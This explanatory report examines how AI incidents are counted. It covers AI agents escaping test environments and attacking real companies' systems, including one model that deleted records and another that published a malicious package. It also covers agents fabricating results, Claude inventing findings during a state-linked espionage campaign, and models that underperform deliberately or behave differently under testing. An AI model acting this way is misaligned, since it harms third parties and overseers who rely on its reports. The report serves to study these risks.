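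### One firm's mistake or an industry-wide pattern

Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mostly on the test setup. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the software and procedures around the models were more at fault than the models' own conduct. Google also told reporters that it did not see its case as misalignment.

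Irregular says the breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that came out of its tests were all part of the same issue, which it has since fixed. The four companies' reports are therefore weaker evidence of a general problem than they appear, because the breaches all resulted from one firm's error. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet.

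The error explains how the models reached real systems but not why they kept attacking them, and Anthropic has moved away from its first account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now says the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

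Part of the evidence for this change comes from experiments in which researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original incident runs and edited the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

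A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped by itself in the original incident after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which is encouraging, but Anthropic's result is a reason not to infer much from a few good outcomes.

The known harm changed less between July and September than the explanation did. Anthropic's July post said the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, because the model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The September account adds that the model deleted records, but by then Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Which incident was most severe depends on whether severity means the damage done or what the behaviour suggests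 about the model.

After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two announcements in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was a fair reading at the time, but the AISI case has since weakened the explanation that a faulty test was responsible, because AISI built its test separately and allowed internet access on purpose. The Hugging Face breach adds another setting, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have therefore each misbehaved in at least two unrelated settings. The publicly described break-ins involving Google's and Meta's models all come from Irregular's tests, so the evidence that those models share the problem is weaker.

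METR has broader evidence that covers more developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated their results. This category is much looser than breaking into a company, and the count depends on where METR looked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study that did not depend on incidents becoming public. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. That supports the industry-wide view, but it is a judgement about what could happen and gives no rate.

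METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed these industry-wide patterns before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) says that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. He also warned that agents now do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible and companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. If so, the chance that a search recognises an incident depends increasingly on the quality of the monitoring systems.

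Two further searches could change the totals. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents covers records from outside the period when they occurred, and Anthropic has allowed its staff to share confidential information with the investigators. The investigation was initially agreed for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In mid-November, METR's publications list included two new reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting but no findings from the investigation.

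## Public databases of AI incidents and how to correct their counts

Anthropic and OpenAI looked for missed incidents by searching their own records, which outsiders cannot do. A count across all companies and uses of AI has to rely mostly on public databases, which draw mainly on news coverage. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

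### How the databases choose what to record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes how each database works and gives its size in mid-2026.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Articles, court filings and posts that contributors submit | Clusters of articles from a news platform |
| Who selects them | Human editors | Language models |
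| What it counts | Alleged harms and near misses | Incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Main counting problem | One entry sometimes covers several events | One event sometimes fills several entries |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. A group of 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happened to read, although some search actively.

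The OECD monitor has broader coverage, but many of its entries are not distinct incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, then screened out OECD entries without real harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier. The stricter screening may explain part of the drop, but duplicates probably explain much of it.

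Because both databases depend on press coverage, they will probably omit a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, but will very likely include a chatbot's shocking reply to one American user if it goes viral.

### What a raw count mixes together

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of times people use AI systems, times the chance of harm per use, times the chance that someone notices and reports the harm. If use triples, the chance of harm per use halves, and people become twice as likely to notice and report it, the count triples even though each use has become safer.

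Self-driving cars allow a rare check on the third factor, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one by up to six months, to allow for late news stories, raised the correlation to only 0.20.

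The most striking mismatch came in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to almost zero, but the database's average monthly count was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase may reflect press attention, but it was small enough to be chance.

The comparison probably understates how well the database records serious crashes. Its entries include incidents outside California and crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, whereas the official reports cover only tests in California and include minor collisions. But the comparison shows that a rise or fall in the database's count is poor evidence of a similar change in collisions.

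The database is also a poor guide to severity. Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 incidents by an impact rating in the database, and none had the top rating of "severe", although fatal crashes happened in that period. The rating seems to reflect effects on society or national security more than physical injury.

Companies in California must also report the miles their cars drive, which makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. The database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, about 1.7 per million. The rate fell slightly between 2020 and 2024, but chance could easily have produced that trend. Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should judge how a risk is developing, using the counts as one input. They demonstrate this by reading the database's reports and picking out Cruise's arrival and departure as turning points, though this isn't a strong test because they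 already knew the history.

Few other kinds of AI have a measure of use as good as miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured use by the stars given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adjusted for media attention with Google search data. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after these adjustments the model put the turning point in March 2022. I would be cautious about that date, since stars measure programmers' interest, not how many fakes people make.

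Comparing two periods can avoid some of these problems if people notice and report the same share of harms in both, because that share cancels out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates how use and harm per use each changed, and uses those changes to classify the risk. A risk is escalating if both grow, mitigating if use grows while harm per use falls, concentrating if use falls while harm per use grows, and receding if both fall. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the risk is unclassifiable.

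The paper's main example is conversations in which American users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that these rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The paper classifies the risk as mitigating because the share of conversations with such harmful replies fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number rose. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, it gives a 59% probability that the risk is mitigating, 32% that it is unclassifiable and 10% that it is escalating.

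The ratio of the two estimates depends only on OpenAI's own assessment of how often its models replied badly, because both estimates start from the same number of conversations. The paper extends that assessment to every company's chatbots. OpenAI made the assessment on especially challenging conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary ones may be lower. If so, the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high.

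### When one affair becomes several entries

The OECD monitor lists the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face twice. Its 21 July entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, covers only Hugging Face and says that nobody stole customer data. Its 28 July entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, adds four more platforms and the extraction of data. OpenAI had published its update about accounts on four other services that day.

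The second entry probably exists because the monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so coverage a week later can look like a new event. Counting entries gives two incidents, and counting the affected platforms in the second entry gives five. The database can therefore overstate the number of incidents, while anyone who reads only the first entry will underestimate how far one of them reached.

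A longer window would catch more of these repeats but would also merge more separate events. News stories about the same incident can appear months or years apart, as new details emerge or a lawsuit begins, so no window length avoids both errors.

The problem is much larger for harms that attract general commentary. The classification framework's search of the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. Removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

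The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem in the same search, because a single entry could cover thousands of people. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

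The researchers argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many other incidents go unreported. This is convincing for harmful chatbot conversations, which may number in the millions, but less so for a small category of dramatic events, such as publicly known break-ins by AI agents, where repeat entries could outnumber missing ones.

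### Correcting for reporting delay

Epidemiologists correct for the low share found in recent months by *nowcasting*, which means estimating the present total from an incomplete count.

The simplest correction starts with a period old enough that nearly all its events have been recorded. Suppose 200 events happened in that period and 80 of them, or 40%, entered the database within a month. If the database now holds 24 events that happened a month ago, and the same share applies, the estimated total is 24/0.4 = 60, including 36 events not yet recorded.

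Even if every event has exactly a 40% chance of being recorded within a month, chance alone makes 24 records consistent with a total of anywhere from about 41 to 79. Whether to act on the recorded 24, the estimate of 60 (24 divided by 0.4) or the upper figure of 79 depends on how harmful it would be to overestimate or underestimate the total.

The method gives the wrong total if the reporting delay changes. If reporting has become faster and the share found after a month is now 60%, the true total is about 40. If it has slowed and the share is 25%, the total is about 96. Look-back reviews are especially troublesome. When a company publishes months of old incidents at once, past delays look long, so the correction inflates the count for recent months even if the company now reports within days. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays among the problems for future research to solve.

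Reporting delays also differ between kinds of incident. In their data, the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, while the mean for self-driving cars was 170 days. A few very late reports raise that mean, and the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days. Applying a single correction to both would overestimate the number of recent deepfake incidents and underestimate the number of recent car incidents.

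Across all kinds of AI, *Whose Risks Count?* found a median delay of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database lists it, and a quarter of incidents took more than 485 days. If new incidents follow the same pattern, a count of events that began 117 days ago needs doubling, and a count of events that began 16 months ago needs to rise by a third.

These multipliers are probably too small, because an incident from 2025 that surfaces in 2028 is not in the data yet, and leaving out such cases makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Abraham and colleagues also discarded records with delays of more than five years or impossible dates, together about 8–13% of records.

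The correction also cannot recover events that will never be reported. The 40% in the example is a share of the events that eventually reached the database, so 60 estimates how many the database will eventually hold. If half of all events never reach it, the true total is 120.

### Estimating what neither list contains

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating how many events are permanently missing from the records, using the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch later and check what fraction is marked.

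If one database lists 60 incidents and another lists 45, with 15 in common, the first contains a third of the second's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 60 × 3 = 180. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap, here 60 × 45/15. The lists contain 90 distinct incidents, so about 90 more would be missing from both. With only 15 matches, chance leaves a range of roughly 120 to 230 for the total.

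The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Databases that depend on the same press coverage violate this assumption. Suppose 360 incidents happened and newspapers covered 180 of them. Two databases that drew 60 and 45 incidents at random from the newspapers would share 15 on average, and the estimate would again be 180, the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The 180 incidents they did not cover have no effect on the calculation.

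The estimate falls further because some stories are much more prominent than others, and both databases will probably include the prominent ones. If this raised the number of shared incidents from 15 to 27, the estimate would be 100, even though newspapers had covered 180.

Mistakes in matching entries matter as much, because the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. The table shows how correcting an error changes the example.

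| Error in the original figures | Corrected list sizes | Corrected overlap | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 45 | 15 | 180 |
| 5 of the 15 matches were really different incidents | 60 and 45 | 10 | 270 |
| The comparison missed 5 genuine matches | 60 and 45 | 20 | 135 |
| 15 of the first list's 60 entries were repeats | 45 and 45 | 15 | 135 |

False matches therefore make the estimate too low, while missed matches and repeat entries make it too high. The OECD's two entries for the July breach show how easily repeats can happen. These errors can offset one another or the effect of shared press coverage, so a plausible total is not evidence that the lists met the assumptions.

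### Sources outside the news

A second list is most useful for this purpose if it does not depend on journalists. *Scheming in the wild* built such a list from about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a shared chat. Language models narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports of AI systems acting deceptively or against their users' wishes, then to 895 with credible evidence. Merging repeats left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some duplicates or merged separate incidents, so the true figure could be slightly higher or lower.

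Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possible reports rose only 1.7-fold. This is decent evidence that the rise in incidents wasn't only due to more online discussion. It doesn't show that AI systems became more likely to misbehave, because the comparison doesn't adjust for how much people used them. If the use of AI agents had grown fivefold, the number of incidents per use would have stayed about the same.

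The total also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They scored each report from 0 to 9 and counted those with at least 5. Of the 698 incidents counted, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182.

The posts on X would not work well as a second list for capture-recapture. The study finds that conventional databases under-represent this kind of behaviour, so very few incidents would probably appear in both lists. Dividing by such a small number would give a huge, unstable estimate that mainly reflects the different kinds of event the two lists record.

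Company filings are also an incomplete source, even though American law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. In another 44%, it had disclosed it both before and after, and in 5% only after.

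Even these figures overstate how much the filings disclose, because the study matched types of risk rather than individual events. It counted a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate content as disclosure of the risk behind a specific false answer. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

The filings also have a gap similar to that of the news-based databases, which tend to miss harms spread thinly over many people. The filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Private companies don't have to file, so the filings leave out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

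Insurance claims could be a more independent source, since they arise from losses rather than news coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their policyholders' private data. To use capture-recapture, they would need to keep the private records separate from the public ones so that they could measure the overlap.

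## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

The break-ins by AI companies' own agents were accidents, and the companies held most of the records. Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because the evidence is split among the attackers, the victims and the company that supplied the model. A prominent case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

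According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, while human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

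Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An investigator who relied on Claude's statements in the logs would also have counted some intrusions that never happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it reported, which makes that figure a more reliable lower bound, but it doesn't explain how it validated them.

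Anthropic originally wrote in its summary post that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which cut the claimed speed roughly a thousandfold. The post lists no other correction to a figure.

### What Anthropic could see

A provider can see activity in its own accounts, including requests and the model's answers and actions. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It could not see what the operators did with other tools or other companies' models. No provider can monitor open-weight models in the same way, because anyone can download and run them privately.

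Anthropic also could not see most of what happened to the victims afterwards. It found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to some victims' systems to other teams, so the damage may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts. Anything those teams took would not appear in Claude's records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a year later, describes cases that show how much a single provider can miss. One attacker had several AI models check findings, so each provider could have seen only part of the work. For a month, the same attacker used only access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which made the activity look like theirs. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers.

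These blind spots affect the campaign's figures differently. Two details in the table come from Logan Graham's December 2025 testimony to Congress, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | What it implies about the true value |
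|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations | Targets found in Claude's records | The group had at least about this many targets |
| "A handful" of intrusions | Successes that Anthropic confirmed | There were at least this many |
| Detection within two weeks | Time since the first hostile activity that Anthropic confirmed | The delay was longer if the group started earlier |
| 80–90% of tactical work | Claude's estimated share | It could be higher or lower |
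| The work of a ten-person team | A preliminary estimate of the labour Claude replaced | It could be higher or lower |

Only the first two figures are strictly lower bounds. The 30 is also a rough upper limit on direct break-ins through the accounts Anthropic found, because the group could not break into an organisation it had not targeted. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but those were attempts, and Graham told Congress that most of them failed.

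By his account, the campaign went undetected for a much shorter time than the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's own models, which the company took three to seven months to notice. This is probably because Anthropic already had systems monitoring customers' accounts for hacking, one of which triggered the investigation, while nobody was searching its old test records.

### The objections of outside researchers

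Security researchers first complained that Anthropic's report lacked evidence they could check. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* adds that organisations could not tell whether they too had been victims.

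This objection matters for the count because published indicators let thousands of organisations search for an attack at once, and some may find intrusions that the provider could not see. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the objection, since the recipients could search their own systems for the attack, but organisations outside those agreements could not use the indicators to do the same.

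Outsiders could not check who was responsible either. As evidence, Klein cited the group's working hours, its choice of targets and similarities to earlier Chinese operations, but said he could not disclose everything. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*, a page on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that catalogues controversies involving companies.

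The other main objection was that Anthropic had exaggerated how autonomous the attack was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought the claim was probably inflated and played down human intervention. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but said it was still unclear how often people had to step in. She also asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

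Anthropic estimated in its summary post that each hacking campaign involved four to six critical human decisions. According to the full report, operators started a campaign by entering a target. If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign, people made up to 180 such decisions, and probably far fewer because most attempts failed early. That is little human work for attacks on 30 organisations, but people still decided whether each attack went ahead.

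Easterly's second question remains open. Claude mostly ran standard security tools that anyone can obtain, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Claude could have done 85% of the work and still made a smaller difference to what the group achieved, if ordinary automation could have done much of that work. Anthropic tried to measure that difference with its ten-person estimate, but it has not published its reasoning.

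The 80–90% figure also depends on which work is counted. The full report applies it to tactical work, the summary post to "the campaign", and Graham to campaign tasks. None of these descriptions clearly includes building the software framework that directed Claude. Klein said that people did this and that it was the hardest part of the whole system. Suppose the tactical work amounted to 100 hours of human labour and Claude did 85 of them. If people also spent 50 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the total would be 85 out of 150 hours, or 57%.

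Klein partly conceded the point, telling CyberScoop that a human operator was still necessary and that Anthropic had therefore not called the operation fully automatic. The summary post made a stronger claim, describing what Anthropic believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the post would probably imagine much less human involvement than Klein described.

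Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where detection was likely, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Her theory is speculative, and the group may simply have wanted the best available tool. But her reasoning implies that the campaigns providers catch may be unrepresentative, since groups that care most about secrecy have good reason to use models that no provider monitors.

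### What later evidence changed

Congress took up the case within two weeks, but its account was not independent confirmation. The letter inviting Anthropic to testify, from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), attributes its description of the campaign to "Anthropic's November 2025 report". The committee was more cautious about autonomy than Anthropic had been, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

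Press coverage also adds less confirmation than its volume suggests. The AI Incident Database records the campaign as one incident with 34 reports. One of them, Inc.'s *Anthropic Has Some Key Advice for Businesses* (2025), takes its account of the attack from Anthropic's announcement, and if the others do too, all 34 amount to one source.

In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein, described the campaign as somewhat broader than the 2025 report had. It stated that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in multiple countries, while the 2025 report had mentioned successful access to technology companies and government agencies. The new description may reflect further findings or may only reclassify the same victims, and it does not include an updated number of victims.

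The study gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100, the highest of any attacker Anthropic had observed. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Because Anthropic assessed all three itself, the score is not independent evidence that the model did most of the work. It also does not measure how much damage the victims suffered.

The best evidence that the practice spread is Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that the way of working it had documented in 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The table compares the 2025 campaign with three of the later operations.

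| Operation | Organisations targeted | Break-ins or thefts described |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Chinese-speaking group that included university students | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | At least 14 |

Two of the three later operations had more targets than the widely reported campaign, and a single person carried out one of those two. The counts are not strictly comparable, partly because the Russian group's total includes organisations that appeared only in its planning and Anthropic followed some operations more closely than others.

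These cases mostly show growth after the first report, not events it had missed. OpenAI's disclosures in autumn 2026, by contrast, mostly described incidents that were several months old. The number of other groups using AI in this way in September 2025 is still unknown.

The Russian case, unlike GTG-1002, also has support from another company's investigation. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own investigation of a method the group used to steal data and spread malicious software. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that Microsoft linked the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with that. Microsoft could not see the group's use of Claude, so its report is better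 evidence that the attacks happened and who was behind them than of how much the model did.

Martin also notes that Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time but gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse it detects. Without those figures, readers cannot tell from provider reports how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are typically more severe than misuse in general. Guru and colleagues examined a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

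Anthropic's interests are another reason for caution. The company has some reason to emphasise what its model did, because it sells AI for cyber defence, which the 2025 report recommends, and because Graham cited the campaign while urging Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But it also has reasons to keep quiet about harm that its product helped cause. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the cases in the 2026 report only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless they have incentives or a legal requirement to share them.

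The full extent of the 2025 campaign is unknown. It probably reached more victims than Anthropic reported, because most gaps in Anthropic's evidence would hide victims, and confirming each intrusion left little chance of counting false ones. I think it is less likely that there were many times more direct break-ins, since Anthropic could see about 30 attempts and most of them failed. It is much harder to estimate an upper limit on the harm from access passed to other teams.

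The claim of autonomy was probably an overstatement, at least as a description of the whole operation. Several of the 2026 operations ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, which makes it more plausible that Claude could do most of the tactical work. But people still chose the targets and reviewed the results in those operations, and some of the most serious break-ins in the 2026 report came from operations where a person directed every step.

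The human share of the work may also be shrinking. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, which Klein called the hardest part, but by 2026 several groups were using publicly available software that did much of the same job. The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work could therefore be more accurate for later attackers than it was for GTG-1002.

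## Capability scores and the effort spent on eliciting them

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got more out of Claude by building its own software around the model. Testers do similar work when they measure what a model can do, and the score they report depends on how much of this work they do. The same model's scores have sometimes differed greatly between two sets of test conditions.

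### Ways to get more from the same model

AISI's elicitation guide, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists the main techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities after training. A tester can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a task into parts, and can provide tools such as a command line or internet access. The tester can also generate several answers and keep the best one, use a harness that takes the model through repeated rounds of work, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. AISI cites research suggesting that these techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Testing a model with a single plain question may therefore greatly understate what a determined user could get it to do.

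Small shortfalls also add up. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with a test that falls slightly short on nine separate settings, such as tools, prompts and reasoning time. If each setting preserves 95% of what the model could do, the test captures 63% overall, and if each preserves 90%, it captures only 39%. Real settings overlap and can compensate for one another, so these figures show only how quickly modest losses can compound.

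Another method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task. It can fail when people write the examples, because the model learns to work as a person would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that agents attempting a set of AI research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to copy the humans might lose a strategy that suits it better.

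Repeated attempts help most when success is rare. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. Attackers usually know whether they got in, and software can check a formal proof, but choosing the best of ten research plans takes judgement.

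Attackers differ in skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so AISI also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what particular kinds of attacker could achieve. The highest score anyone has elicited is the best available lower bound on a model's capability, but it may be well above the score a novice could elicit.

### When a low score can rule something out

To decide whether a model is safe enough to use, a developer needs an upper bound on the harm it could do, but a test result gives a lower bound on what it can do. Redwood Research explains how elicitation can connect the two. The developer replaces the people or model it is worried about with a substitute at least as dangerous, and measures how much harm the substitute can do.

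*Human-bounding elicitation* applies this to misuse, which Barnett and Thiergart also discuss, by having testers stand in for attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* addresses what a model might do by itself if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. The developer needs a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might. It is much harder to show that this substitute is bad enough, and Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". A low score is also less reassuring because a model may underperform deliberately or act differently when it recognises a test.

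Redwood's analysis applies to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Because harnesses and training methods improve, a reassuring result holds only for a limited time, even if nobody changes the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as this happens, but once it publishes the weights, no testing team can match everyone who might later improve the model.

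### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark published results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

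| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results on each harness. The 37-point gap between them is close to the smallest in the table, so a tester who had used the Standard harness at low effort would have underestimated capability by far more. Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, so more reasoning did not always help.

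The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Elicitation often costs more, but here the gain came from giving the model a memory of its own work. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so this benchmark can't measure how much more a better harness would elicit.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games once the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. The result calls for some caution because OpenAI ran the comparison itself and used it to recommend its own software interface, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the claim more credible.

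ARC Prize reports both figures because the Standard harness is better for comparing models, since it is the same for every developer's model, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher figure is the relevant one for a lower bound on capability.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score about thirteen times as high as Sol's, but on the Standard harness alone it was about eight times as high. The same mistake could matter in safety testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes assessments that compare a new model with one that developers already consider safe. These assessments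 work only if the testers treat both models consistently.

### Budgets and repeated attempts on unsolved problems

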